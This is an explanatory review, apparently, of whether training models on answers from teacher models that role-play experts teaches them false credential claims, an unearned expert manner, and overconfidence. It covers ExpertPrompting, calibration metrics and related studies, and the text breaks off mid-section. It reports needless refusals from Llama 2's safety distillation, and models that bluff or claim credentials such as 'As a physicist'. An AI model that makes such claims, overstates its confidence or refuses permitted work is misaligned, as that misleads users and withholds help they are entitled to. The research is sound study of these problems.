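# Whether distilling from role-played experts teaches models to overstate their authority

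## How role-played experts are used to make training data

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of questions with good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. People used to write those answers, but models now often do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this synthetic data as having moved from a niche technique to a core component of how developers train models. It also warns that such data tends to lack variety and to inherit errors and fabrications from the model that wrote it.

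The teacher is the model that writes the training answers, and the student is the model that developers train on them. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers, or its probabilities over words, is called distillation. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the teacher as usually the more proficient of the two. The same model can also fill both roles.

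A role prompt is an instruction to answer as a given person, such as "You are a neurosurgeon". Role-played expert data consists of training answers that a teacher model writes under an expert role prompt. The teacher can imitate a surgeon's assurance without the years of practice behind it, drawing only on what it has absorbed about surgery. A student model trained on these answers might pick up the assured manner and the claims to experience without gaining any competence.

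Several practices resemble distilling from role-played experts, but not all of them put an expert's voice into the answers. *UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had one copy of ChatGPT play a doctor and another play a patient to turn clinical notes into synthetic consultations for training. The notes limited what the two could discuss, and a separate module checked that the dialogue covered the essential information. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used personas only to generate questions, which the model then answered with no role in its prompt. *LegalOne* (2026) had a large Qwen3 model write step-by-step reasoning from legal textbooks, papers and commentaries, which constrained the content. The reasoning was explicitly meant to "mirror professional legal discourse".

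### ExpertPrompting, step by step

The best-documented case of role-played expert data in the full sense is *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, a reasonable choice at the time. It started with 52,000 instructions that Stanford CRFM had released with *Alpaca* (2023). The Stanford team had generated them from 175 human-written examples by prompting an OpenAI model, for less than $500.

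Xu and colleagues wanted a different expert for every instruction, so they could not write all the descriptions by hand. Instead, they prepared three examples for GPT-3.5 to imitate. These paired a request to list effects of deforestation with an environmental scientist whose work had shaped policy on forest management, a request to describe an eclipse in a phrase with an astronomer, and a request to label the parts of speech in "The dog barked at the postman" with a linguist. Given these examples and a new instruction, GPT-3.5 described a suitable expert. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it produced a physicist with an "in-depth understanding" of atomic composition.

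The researchers then placed each identity in front of its instruction, added a line asking GPT-3.5 to answer given that background, and collected its responses. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on the 52,000 responses and called the student model ExpertLLaMA.

The identities include a biography as well as a profession. The astronomer's, for example, includes the line "You have witnessed and studied many eclipses throughout your career". The identities also outline the answer. The physicist's description already mentions protons, neutrons, electrons in shells, and the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces. GPT-3.5's answer under that identity covers all of these, while its answer to the same question without the identity leaves out the forces. So when an answer improves under such a prompt, the improvement may come from the role or from the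 hints.

A comparison in the paper supports this. Plain answers averaged 108 words, while answers under the detailed identities averaged 138, over a quarter more, although nobody had asked for longer answers. When the researchers instead used one fixed sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field, the average was about 109 words.

GPT-3.5 occasionally opened an answer with words such as "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure", which Xu and colleagues write "is not what we intended". They deleted these openings in post-processing. OFA-Sys' *ExpertLLaMA* (2023), the project's code repository, describes the filter as a simple rule-based removal of "As a ..." expressions. Neither document gives the number of affected answers. Such a rule would probably miss a later remark about "my patients". More importantly, it leaves the role's other effects on the answer in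 place.

The student model almost certainly did not receive the identity text during training, though this is only implicit in the paper. The released data file keeps the identity in a separate field from the instruction and the answer, and OFA-Sys describes the training as following the Alpaca recipe. Alpaca's training template, shown in a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, has slots for an instruction, an optional input and a response, but none for an identity. The project's demo code on Hugging Face also gives the trained student the user's instruction without an identity. The demo's markers differ from Alpaca's, so the developers changed the format somewhere, which leaves a little room for doubt. If this reading is right, LLaMA 7B learned to answer a question about atoms, with no identity attached, the way GPT-3.5 answered it while playing a physicist.

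The researchers trained a second LLaMA 7B on GPT-3.5's plain answers to the same instructions. The two students' training differed only in whether the teacher had a role, so the setup is nearly a direct test of whether role-played data teaches overstatement. The researchers compared the students' overall answer quality, as rated by GPT-4, but did not measure whether either student's confidence matched its accuracy.

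### Keeping the role prompt or removing it

A developer who has collected role-played answers must decide whether the student model's input will include the role prompt with the question or only the question. In context distillation, the developer leaves out the prompt and trains the student to answer as the teacher model did when given the prompt.

The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let $q$ be a question, $r$ a role, $a$ an answer, and $P_T(a \mid q, r)$ the teacher's probability of giving that answer in that role. If the role prompt stays in, training pulls the student's $P_S(a \mid q, r)$ towards the teacher's distribution, and a question without a role gets no direct training at all. If the role prompt comes out, the student has only $q$ to go on, and the best it can do is to match the average over the roles the teacher played:

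$$P_S(a \mid q) \approx \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P_T(a \mid q, r)$$

Here $P(r \mid q)$ is the share of training examples in which the teacher played role $r$ for a question like $q$. ExpertPrompting assigned a distinguished specialist to every instruction, so the sum has no term for a layperson or a plain assistant. Removing the role prompts from the training data could therefore make the expert's way of answering the student's default, even if the student doesn't represent itself as a physicist, because its fine-tuning data contains no other way of answering. Keeping the prompts lets the student associate the behaviour with them, though experiments would have to show whether the behaviour then appears only when the student is prompted that way.

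What follows is indirect evidence: it comes from context distillation with other kinds of prompt, and these experiments scored things like accuracy and safety, not stated confidence. The technique goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), whose prompt $C$ consisted of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The researchers trained a model without the prompt to match its own predictions with it, using the loss

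$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the one in training, $X$ ordinary text, and $D_{KL}$ a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They remarked that repeated rounds might resemble loading a model with a "pseudo-identity". One of their findings bears on experts. The prompt improved scores on avoiding harm even though none of its conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. A character sketch, then, can carry traits that it never spells out, and for an expert the obvious candidate is assurance.

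Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, tested how much of a prompt's effect remains after the prompt is removed. They gave a teacher model full task instructions and gave the student, initially the same model, only the raw inputs. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the teacher scored 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, closing about three quarters of the gap without seeing the instructions.

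Another of their experiments tested which cue a student learns to associate with a behaviour. They numbered four tasks and trained the student to perform each task when it saw that task's number. When each number appeared with only one kind of text, the student largely ignored the number and relied on the text. Given the wrong number, it still performed the text's usual task with 61% accuracy, compared with 68% given the right number. When the researchers mixed the texts across numbers, the figure for wrong numbers fell to 16%. By analogy, if a teacher answers every medical question as a doctor and everything else plainly, a student may adopt the doctor's voice whenever a question sounds medical. If the teacher plays an expert on everything, as in ExpertPrompting, the student has no plain answers to compare with the expert ones.

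For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers had the model answer hostile requests under lines such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", varying the line with adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". They then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the line removed. This made weak answers safer, but it could make good answers vaguer, because the model tended to "overemphasize the preprompt" and fall back on generic concerns. Using the method on harmless requests could also produce more needless refusals. The developers therefore restricted it to hostile requests and kept a distilled answer only when a separate scoring model preferred it. An expert's manner could carry over into a fine-tuned model in the same way as a cautious assistant's, but the Llama 2 team was not looking for that.

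Distillation from role-played experts is still in use, and medicine is one of its standard test cases. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a prompt describing an assistant that specialises in medical topics and gives a clear, well-structured rationale. The student writes its own answers without the prompt, and a teacher that has the prompt scores every token, so the student is corrected on text it would actually produce. ExpertLLaMA, by contrast, imitated a fixed set of teacher answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions rose from 68.4% with no prompt to 72.2% with the prompt, and to 76.7% after distillation with no prompt. This gain gives developers a good reason to use the method. Because the training covered the explanations as well as the chosen options, the student also learns a way of explaining.

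In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took student models that had been trained to behave as if they had a prompt, and gave them that prompt again. In 8 of 14 configurations this lowered accuracy, and it often overturned answers that had been right without the prompt. The standard training objective constrains only the student's behaviour without the prompt. Anyone checking a student trained on role-played experts would therefore have to test it both with and without a role.

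### Three ways to overstate authority

"Overstating authority" can mean at least three things. An answer may use an expert register (the wording, structure and tone of a professional) without the content to support it. A model's stated confidence, meaning how likely it says it is to be right, in words or numbers, may exceed its accuracy. Or the answer may make a false credential claim by saying that the speaker has a licence, a degree or professional experience.

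A model can sound like an expert, overstate its confidence, or falsely claim a credential without doing the other two. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, where the right answer is about 70 °C. One model writes a polished paragraph on barometric pressure and vapour equilibrium, arrives at 85 °C, and puts its chance of being right at 30%. Only its expert tone is misleading. A second model answers "85 degrees, 95% sure" and gives the same confidence on a hundred such questions, half of which it gets right. It is far too confident, though it doesn't sound like an expert. A third model answers "I'm a chemist; roughly 70, maybe 60% sure" and is right on 60% of such questions. Its answer and stated probability are accurate, but its claim to be a chemist is a lie.

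Overconfidence and credential claims can also occur separately in real cases. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on hard ten-option questions, which they answered correctly only 16% to 29% of the time. Even without a role or credential, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. GPT-3.5's leaked physicist response included a credential claim before a textbook description of the atom, but no probability.

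The credential claim also becomes false if the student repeats it outside the role-play. GPT-3.5 wrote "As a physicist" because it had just been instructed to be one, but a user who asks the student a plain question has set up no such role. ExpertPrompting's filter addresses only this problem, not the register or whatever level of confidence the student has learned.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

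Only stated confidence has an established mathematical treatment. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence stated for answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

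The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition and reports that the models it tested gave 88% confidence on average in their preferred answers. A gap of zero can still hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

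Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (ten equal-width bins in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for instance), takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

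The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Take a model that is right on 60 of 100 questions and always gives 90%. Its gap is 30 points. Each right answer contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier score and each wrong one $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$. Had it always given 60%, the score would have been $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. For any constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $p$, the arithmetic reduces to

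$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The penalty for overconfidence is the square of the gap between stated confidence and true accuracy, so a gap of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.09. A model that states the same confidence for every answer therefore scores best when that confidence equals its true accuracy. A score that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

*CALIBER* (2026) objects to relying on ECE alone because a model that always states 60% confidence gives little help in deciding which of its answers to trust. It adds AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5. Four hypothetical models, each right on 60 of 100 questions, show how the two measures differ.

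| Stated confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on one half, 30% on the other; 30 right in each | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% on one half (45 right), 30% on the other (15 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The Brier score is an imperfect measure of overconfidence because it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims certainty scores 0.10, better than any model in the table, even though its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points. If a role prompt changed both accuracy and confidence, the Brier score could improve while the overconfidence gap grew. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

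All of these measures need a probability, and an ordinary answer, such as the physicist's account of the atom, doesn't contain one, so the tester has to ask for it. Models do not always reply with a figure that a program can read, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* set a minimum rate of readable replies before counting a result. It also found that the stated figures were 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities the same models assigned to their answer tokens.

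## Three views of what such data teaches

ExpertPrompting did not compare its two student models' confidence with their accuracy, so at least three views of what such data teaches remain reasonable. The usefulness view is that an expert's voice improves training data and does no harm. The transfer view is that the student picks up the expert's voice and certainty without the competence. The other-causes view is that models do overstate their confidence, but mainly because of how developers grade and reward them.

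Most of the evidence for all three views is indirect. A few projects trained student models on role-played expert data, but they measured accuracy or general quality, not whether the models overstated their authority. The rest comes from distillation with no known expert role, or from finished models given no role.

### The voice is useful and harmless

Developers mostly hold this view in practice and seldom argue for it, so the case for it has to be drawn from their reasons for building data as they do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave unusually explicit reasons in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*. They were building a Chinese medical chatbot by distilling ChatGPT, and they compared ChatGPT's replies with those of real doctors. ChatGPT did well on patience, detail and presentation, but they marked it as lacking diagnostic ability, citing the reply "As a language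 model, I am unable to provide medical diagnoses". In their example of a patient with a stomach ache, ChatGPT listed general remedies, while the doctor asked where the pain was, how long it had lasted and what the patient had eaten, and then suggested acute gastroenteritis.

The sentence they objected to is both a refusal and an AI disclosure. A developer who trains away the refusal will probably lose the disclosure too, unless some training answers include the disclosure followed by the requested help.

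Zhang and colleagues combined four datasets. ChatGPT wrote 61,400 single answers under a prompt that made it an "experienced" member of some medical profession. It also wrote 68,888 conversations in which one copy played the doctor and another the patient. Real doctors supplied 69,768 answers and 25,986 conversations, which a language model then polished. In the synthetic conversations, the doctor's prompt included a real doctor's diagnosis from the case record, so the role-play determined only how that diagnosis was delivered.

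They also trained one student on only the real data and another on only the ChatGPT data. The first asked clarifying questions, as a doctor would, but its answers were short. The second gave tidy, detailed suggestions, tended not to settle on a diagnosis, and seemed to the researchers like a "non-doctor friend". This is direct evidence for the usefulness view, because ChatGPT's caution seems to have persisted through both the doctor role and the distillation. The evidence is thin, though, since the researchers judged the difference by reading answers and printed the replies to only one question, from a patient with blistered hands. The finished model's reply was the most doctor-like of the four they printed. It suggested a blistering form of eczema and wrongly said that a viral infection causes it.

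Other developers have used real doctors' replies to teach a model a doctor's manner. For *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 real exchanges from an online consultation site because they expected synthetic ones to be too specific and to lack variety. Using real exchanges removes most of the doubt about the teacher's competence, but credential claims remain a problem. A physician can truthfully write "in my practice", but the phrase becomes false when the student model repeats it.

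Roles can also add variety. A model asked repeatedly for a maths problem tends to produce similar ones. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built Persona Hub, a collection of just over a billion short descriptions of people. They showed a model web pages and asked who would be likely to read or write each one. They then asked who was close to that person, which brought in people who leave little trace online, such as children. GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million maths problems, each with a different persona in the prompt, and GPT-4o solved them under the ordinary instruction "You are a helpful assistant". A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 1.07 million of these scored 64.9% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 49.6% for the standard chat version of the same model.

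The personas in that experiment shaped only the questions, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of an expert's voice. But Ge and colleagues also had models write articles in character, and these articles are role-played expert data in the full sense. One began "As a horticulturist with a passion for native Australian flora" and offered "my top picks" for dry gardens. The researchers recommend such texts for training and released 10,000 knowledge-rich articles. In February 2025 they added 370 million personas with "extraordinary expertise". They argue that each persona draws out knowledge that a model already has but wouldn't use for an ordinary request. If that's right, a role can improve the teacher model's answer without adding to what it knows.

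Both uses of roles continue. In 2025, Yin and colleagues used personas from Persona Hub to write questions. When they replaced those questions with ones from an existing dataset, the trained model did noticeably worse in comparisons of chat quality. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a set of synthetic people that NVIDIA matched to census statistics and used for chat and safety data. The Japanese company NTT DATA used a version of the set to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. These personas represent a population, so they add variety more than authority.

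*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case of a current expert role. The team trained cybersecurity models partly on conversations in which a Qwen3 model acted as "a helpful cybersecurity expert". In some of these, the user was also a character, such as a student or a programmer. The Qwen3 model worked from vetted documents, so it had little need to rely on memory. The same model then scored each sample on six qualities, including factuality and consistency, and the team discarded those scoring below 8 out of 10 overall. The finished models were 13.1 and 8.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the models they started from. Those gains come from the whole training process, and it's unclear how much the expert role contributed. None of the six scores measured whether an answer's certainty matched the evidence for it.

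The usefulness view also requires the teacher's competence to reach the student. Its supporters can cite *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026), which distilled a large medical model into much smaller ones. It first compared three candidate teachers, on the grounds that the teacher's ceiling "directly bounds" the student's. Its recipe raised a small general-purpose model's average score on seven medical tests from 28.4% to 52.2%. This evidence is indirect because the teacher had medical training of its own, so its competence didn't depend on playing a role, and because two of the four training stages rewarded right answers instead of imitation.

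The usefulness view comes down to four premises:

1. An expert role improves training data by adding variety, drawing out unused knowledge, or getting the teacher to commit to an answer.
2. Source documents, known diagnoses and filters can keep the content right.
3. The student gains competence from the answers as well as a manner.
4. The expert voice neither raises the student's stated confidence further above its accuracy nor leads it to claim credentials.

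The projects above give reasonable support to the first three, at least for well-sourced data. There is little evidence for the fourth beyond the "non-doctor friend".

### The voice transfers and the competence does not

The opposing case starts from what a role prompt can do. Telling GPT-3.5 that it is a physicist changes the text it is responding to, but the model has learned no more physics than before. The argument then runs through four links:

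5. The role gives the teacher no new knowledge, so its accuracy rises little or not at all.
6. The role makes the teacher express more certainty.
7. The student copies this certainty more readily than any competence behind it.
8. The student never sees the role prompt, so it answers plain questions in the expert's manner.

Ge and colleagues' argument about unused knowledge is a serious challenge to premise 5. A defender of the transfer view can reply that a role cannot supply facts the teacher never learned. Ovadia and colleagues seem to have recognised a similar limit when they gave documents to their cybersecurity expert. ExpertPrompting's physicist had only a biography and an outline of the answer. How much accuracy a role adds has to be tested on finished models.

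Premise 6 is plausible because of how these models learn. A language model predicts what a given writer would say next, and specialists often state conclusions they have already checked. A model imitating them can reproduce their confident conclusions without checking them. But good specialists also say when a case is unclear or outside their field, and the prompt for HuatuoGPT's teacher told it to ask questions when a patient had given too little information. So the effect may depend on which kind of expert the prompt describes, and an "experienced" or "distinguished" one seems more likely to sound sure.

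The reasoning behind premise 7 is that the student has far more chances to learn the experts' manner than any one fact. In 52,000 expert answers, an assured opening may appear thousands of times and a particular fact about eclipses only once. This fits the study by Gudibande and colleagues, in which models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. Those models' training data included no expert roles, so the support is indirect.

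Premise 8 follows from removing the role prompt, as context distillation does.

Someone who accepts only some of these links can still expect one kind of overstatement and not another.

| Kind of overstatement | 5: no added accuracy | 6: more certainty | 7: manner outpaces competence | 8: role prompt lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert register without the content to support it | Needed | Not needed; a change of wording is enough | Needed | Needed on plain questions |
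| Larger overconfidence gap | Only in part | Needed | Helps, but not always needed | Needed on plain questions |
| False credential claim | Not needed | Not needed | Copying the claim is enough | Needed |

The entries for the overconfidence gap are easier to follow with some arithmetic. Suppose the role raises the teacher's average stated confidence by $\Delta c$ percentage points and its accuracy by $\Delta a$. Let the student take on a share $\lambda$ of the rise in confidence and a share $\mu$ of the rise in accuracy. Compared with a student trained on the same teacher's plain answers, its overconfidence gap changes by

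$$\Delta G = \lambda\,\Delta c - \mu\,\Delta a$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert role raises the teacher's confidence by 10 points and its accuracy by 4, and that the student picks up 80% of the added confidence and half of the added accuracy. The gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy then grows by $0.8 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 6$ points, so the student becomes more overconfident even though the role made the teacher more accurate. If the role had added 5 points to each and the student had picked up all of both, the gap would not have changed.

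This argument is weaker for numerical confidence, because expert answers usually contain no probabilities. The student learns from assured prose, and its numerical confidence will rise only if that assurance carries over to the figure it gives when a user asks how sure it is. That may happen only in part, and it needs a separate test. Confidence stated in words, such as "almost certainly", is closer to what the student has practised.

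Credential claims require only that the teacher wrote phrases like "As a horticulturist" in character, the filter missed some, and the student repeated one where no user had set up a role.

### Overconfidence comes mainly from elsewhere

Models are overconfident even when they are not given an expert role. For instance, the gaps of 60 to 78 points on hard ten-option questions came from models without one. Supporters of the other-causes view therefore look for the causes in the rest of the training process.

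*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge amount of text, produces errors but not much miscalibration. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Yet its probabilities tend to match its accuracy. Pretraining penalises poor predictions, so if scaling the model's high probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training tends to make that correction. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show a good match on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and a worse one after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others.

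Kalai and colleagues then turn to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40 scores 60 if it admits ignorance and can expect 70 if it guesses. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour the guesser. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

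They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain.

Training can also create the same incentive directly, including in medical models. In the reinforcement learning stages of MedPsy, Vitabile and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer with reasoning, 0.5 for a right answer without it, and 0.1 for a wrong answer with reasoning. Answering "I don't know" could earn no more than a wrong answer. A student model could learn to bluff from these rewards even if its teacher had never role-played a doctor.

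Grading of this kind explains why models guess, but not why they claim to be sure, because "85 degrees, 30% sure" and "85 degrees, 95% sure" get the same mark when the answer is wrong. Preference training may explain the confidence. Developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises two accounts of how this could lead to overconfidence. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to answers expressed with high confidence, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that a model optimised for the preferred answer puts too much probability on one answer at the expense of the alternatives.

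In HuatuoGPT, the student model trained on both real and role-played data began asking patients follow-up questions only after a reward stage. A finished model's bedside manner may therefore depend as much on what its developers rewarded as on whose answers it imitated.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the effect of post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the usual chat format raised it to 0.22. The calibration figures are based on the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, not on stated confidence.

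Their most distinctive finding does concern stated confidence. They placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so the model was often judging an answer it would not have chosen. On average, the model's confidence was higher when the answer appeared in its own turn, by 18 points when it gave a percentage and by 27 points when it chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The percentage effect ranged from under 2 points for the largest Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 11 points in percentages and 22 in phrases.

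Since only one of the four options can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to roughly 198% to 315% in the model's own turn, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% in the user's turn. Phrasing may explain part of the difference, because the request for a percentage also changed from "the answer" to "your answer". Even so, the experiment found substantial overconfidence without using a role-played expert.

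The other-causes view needs five premises:

9. After pretraining, a model's probabilities roughly match its accuracy.
10. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.
11. Preference training rewards answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right.
12. Models give more confidence to an answer when it appears as their own.
13. Compared with these effects, an expert role in the training data adds little.

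There is decent evidence for premises 9 to 12, but they don't establish premise 13. Post-training usually includes both imitation of example answers and preference training, and the comparison of pretrained and post-trained models doesn't separate their effects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main drivers of miscalibration. Role-played expert data is synthetic data for instruction tuning, so some of the overconfidence this view attributes to other causes may come from this kind of data.

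### Where the views part

The three views can all be partly right. A student model might be 30 points overconfident because of grading and preference training, and another 5 points because its teacher played a surgeon. The dispute is about the size of the role-play effect, and about credentials.

One disagreement is over how an expert role changes the teacher's accuracy and confidence. It can be tested by asking the same model the same questions with and without the role and measuring how much both change. The usefulness view predicts that accuracy will rise at least as much as confidence, while the transfer view predicts that confidence will rise more. The other-causes view predicts that any difference between the two rises will be small compared with the gap between confidence and accuracy without the role. Such tests use models that are already trained, so they can support or undermine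 premises 5 and 6 but can't show what a student would learn.

Even if a teacher grows overconfident in a role, its student may inherit little of that overconfidence, and later preference training may outweigh the rest. The cleanest comparison would train two students as ExpertPrompting did, but measure the confidence and accuracy of both before and after any reward stage. The tester would have to present answers to both students in the same way, or the extra confidence that models give their own answers could be mistaken for an effect of the role. Distillation studies without roles can show whether confidence transfers more easily than accuracy (premise 7), but not whether a role adds to this effect.

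Third, the views disagree about whether the student will claim credentials when nobody has given it a role. The usefulness view holds only if filtering and later training remove such claims. The transfer view predicts that some will survive, most likely on questions that sound like the expert's own field. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading is of little help on this point, because claiming to be a doctor earns no marks on a multiple-choice test. Any experiment to test this would also have to count credential claims separately from AI disclosures, because a student can stop writing "As a language model" without claiming to be a doctor. A patient reading its advice may still find it easier to assume that it is one when the disclosure is missing.

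## Whether playing an expert makes a model more accurate or only more confident

The transfer view starts from the claims that playing an expert adds little or no accuracy to the teacher's answers (premise 5) and makes the teacher express more certainty (premise 6). The evidence on both is indirect because it comes from finished models given role prompts, not from student models trained on their answers.

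### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested expert roles in their advice to developers. In *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested that advice on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. They also used 300 ten-option questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The expert prompts told the model it was "a world-class expert" in a named field.

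No expert role reliably improved any model on GPQA Diamond, even when the field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and the team counted nine significant losses. All five expert roles modestly helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (uncertainty range roughly 3 to 15). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, but it did 9.8 points better on GPQA Diamond when told that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which suggests that any single improvement may not mean much.

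These ranges are too wide to rule out a true gain of 2 or 3 points. The baseline also included some flattery, since the standard system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

Roles that implied ignorance had a clearer effect. o4-mini scored lower on GPQA Diamond when playing a layperson, a young child or a toddler, and GPT-4o scored lower when playing a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". A role can apparently stop a model from using what it knows, but calling the model world-class doesn't give it new knowledge.

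Larger samples do show small gains. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on more than 21,000 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts used a fixed label, such as "expert in biology". For others, Gemma-2-27B wrote a label for each question at one of three levels of specificity, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. Depending on the model and the type of label, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. On average, only the two narrower levels brought a significant gain. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points.

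The effect also differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with the middle level of specialisation and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given the narrowest labels, got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

These gains offer some support for Ge and colleagues' argument that a role draws out knowledge a model has but wouldn't otherwise use. They may also come from hints in the roles. One of the narrow labels, an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", identifies the mathematics the question is about, and ExpertPrompting's identities revealed far more.

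Details irrelevant to the task could affect accuracy more than an expert role did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, and recorded the worst result among twelve names or six colours. In the most extreme cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Taking the worst of several results exaggerates the typical effect, but a developer who sees an expert role shift accuracy by two points should check whether "Your favorite color is green" shifts it as much.

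Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found more harm. They used ExpertPrompting's template to create their roles, so theirs is the accuracy test closest to real role-played expert data. They wrote each role at three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. In their main comparison, MMLU accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the full description.

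Hu and colleagues also had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, score answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding and slightly for humanities and mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format, not to new facts. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when playing a mathematician it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

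The effects were uneven across the five models in their full results. The matched role is the one the researchers chose for each subject. The last two models are reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

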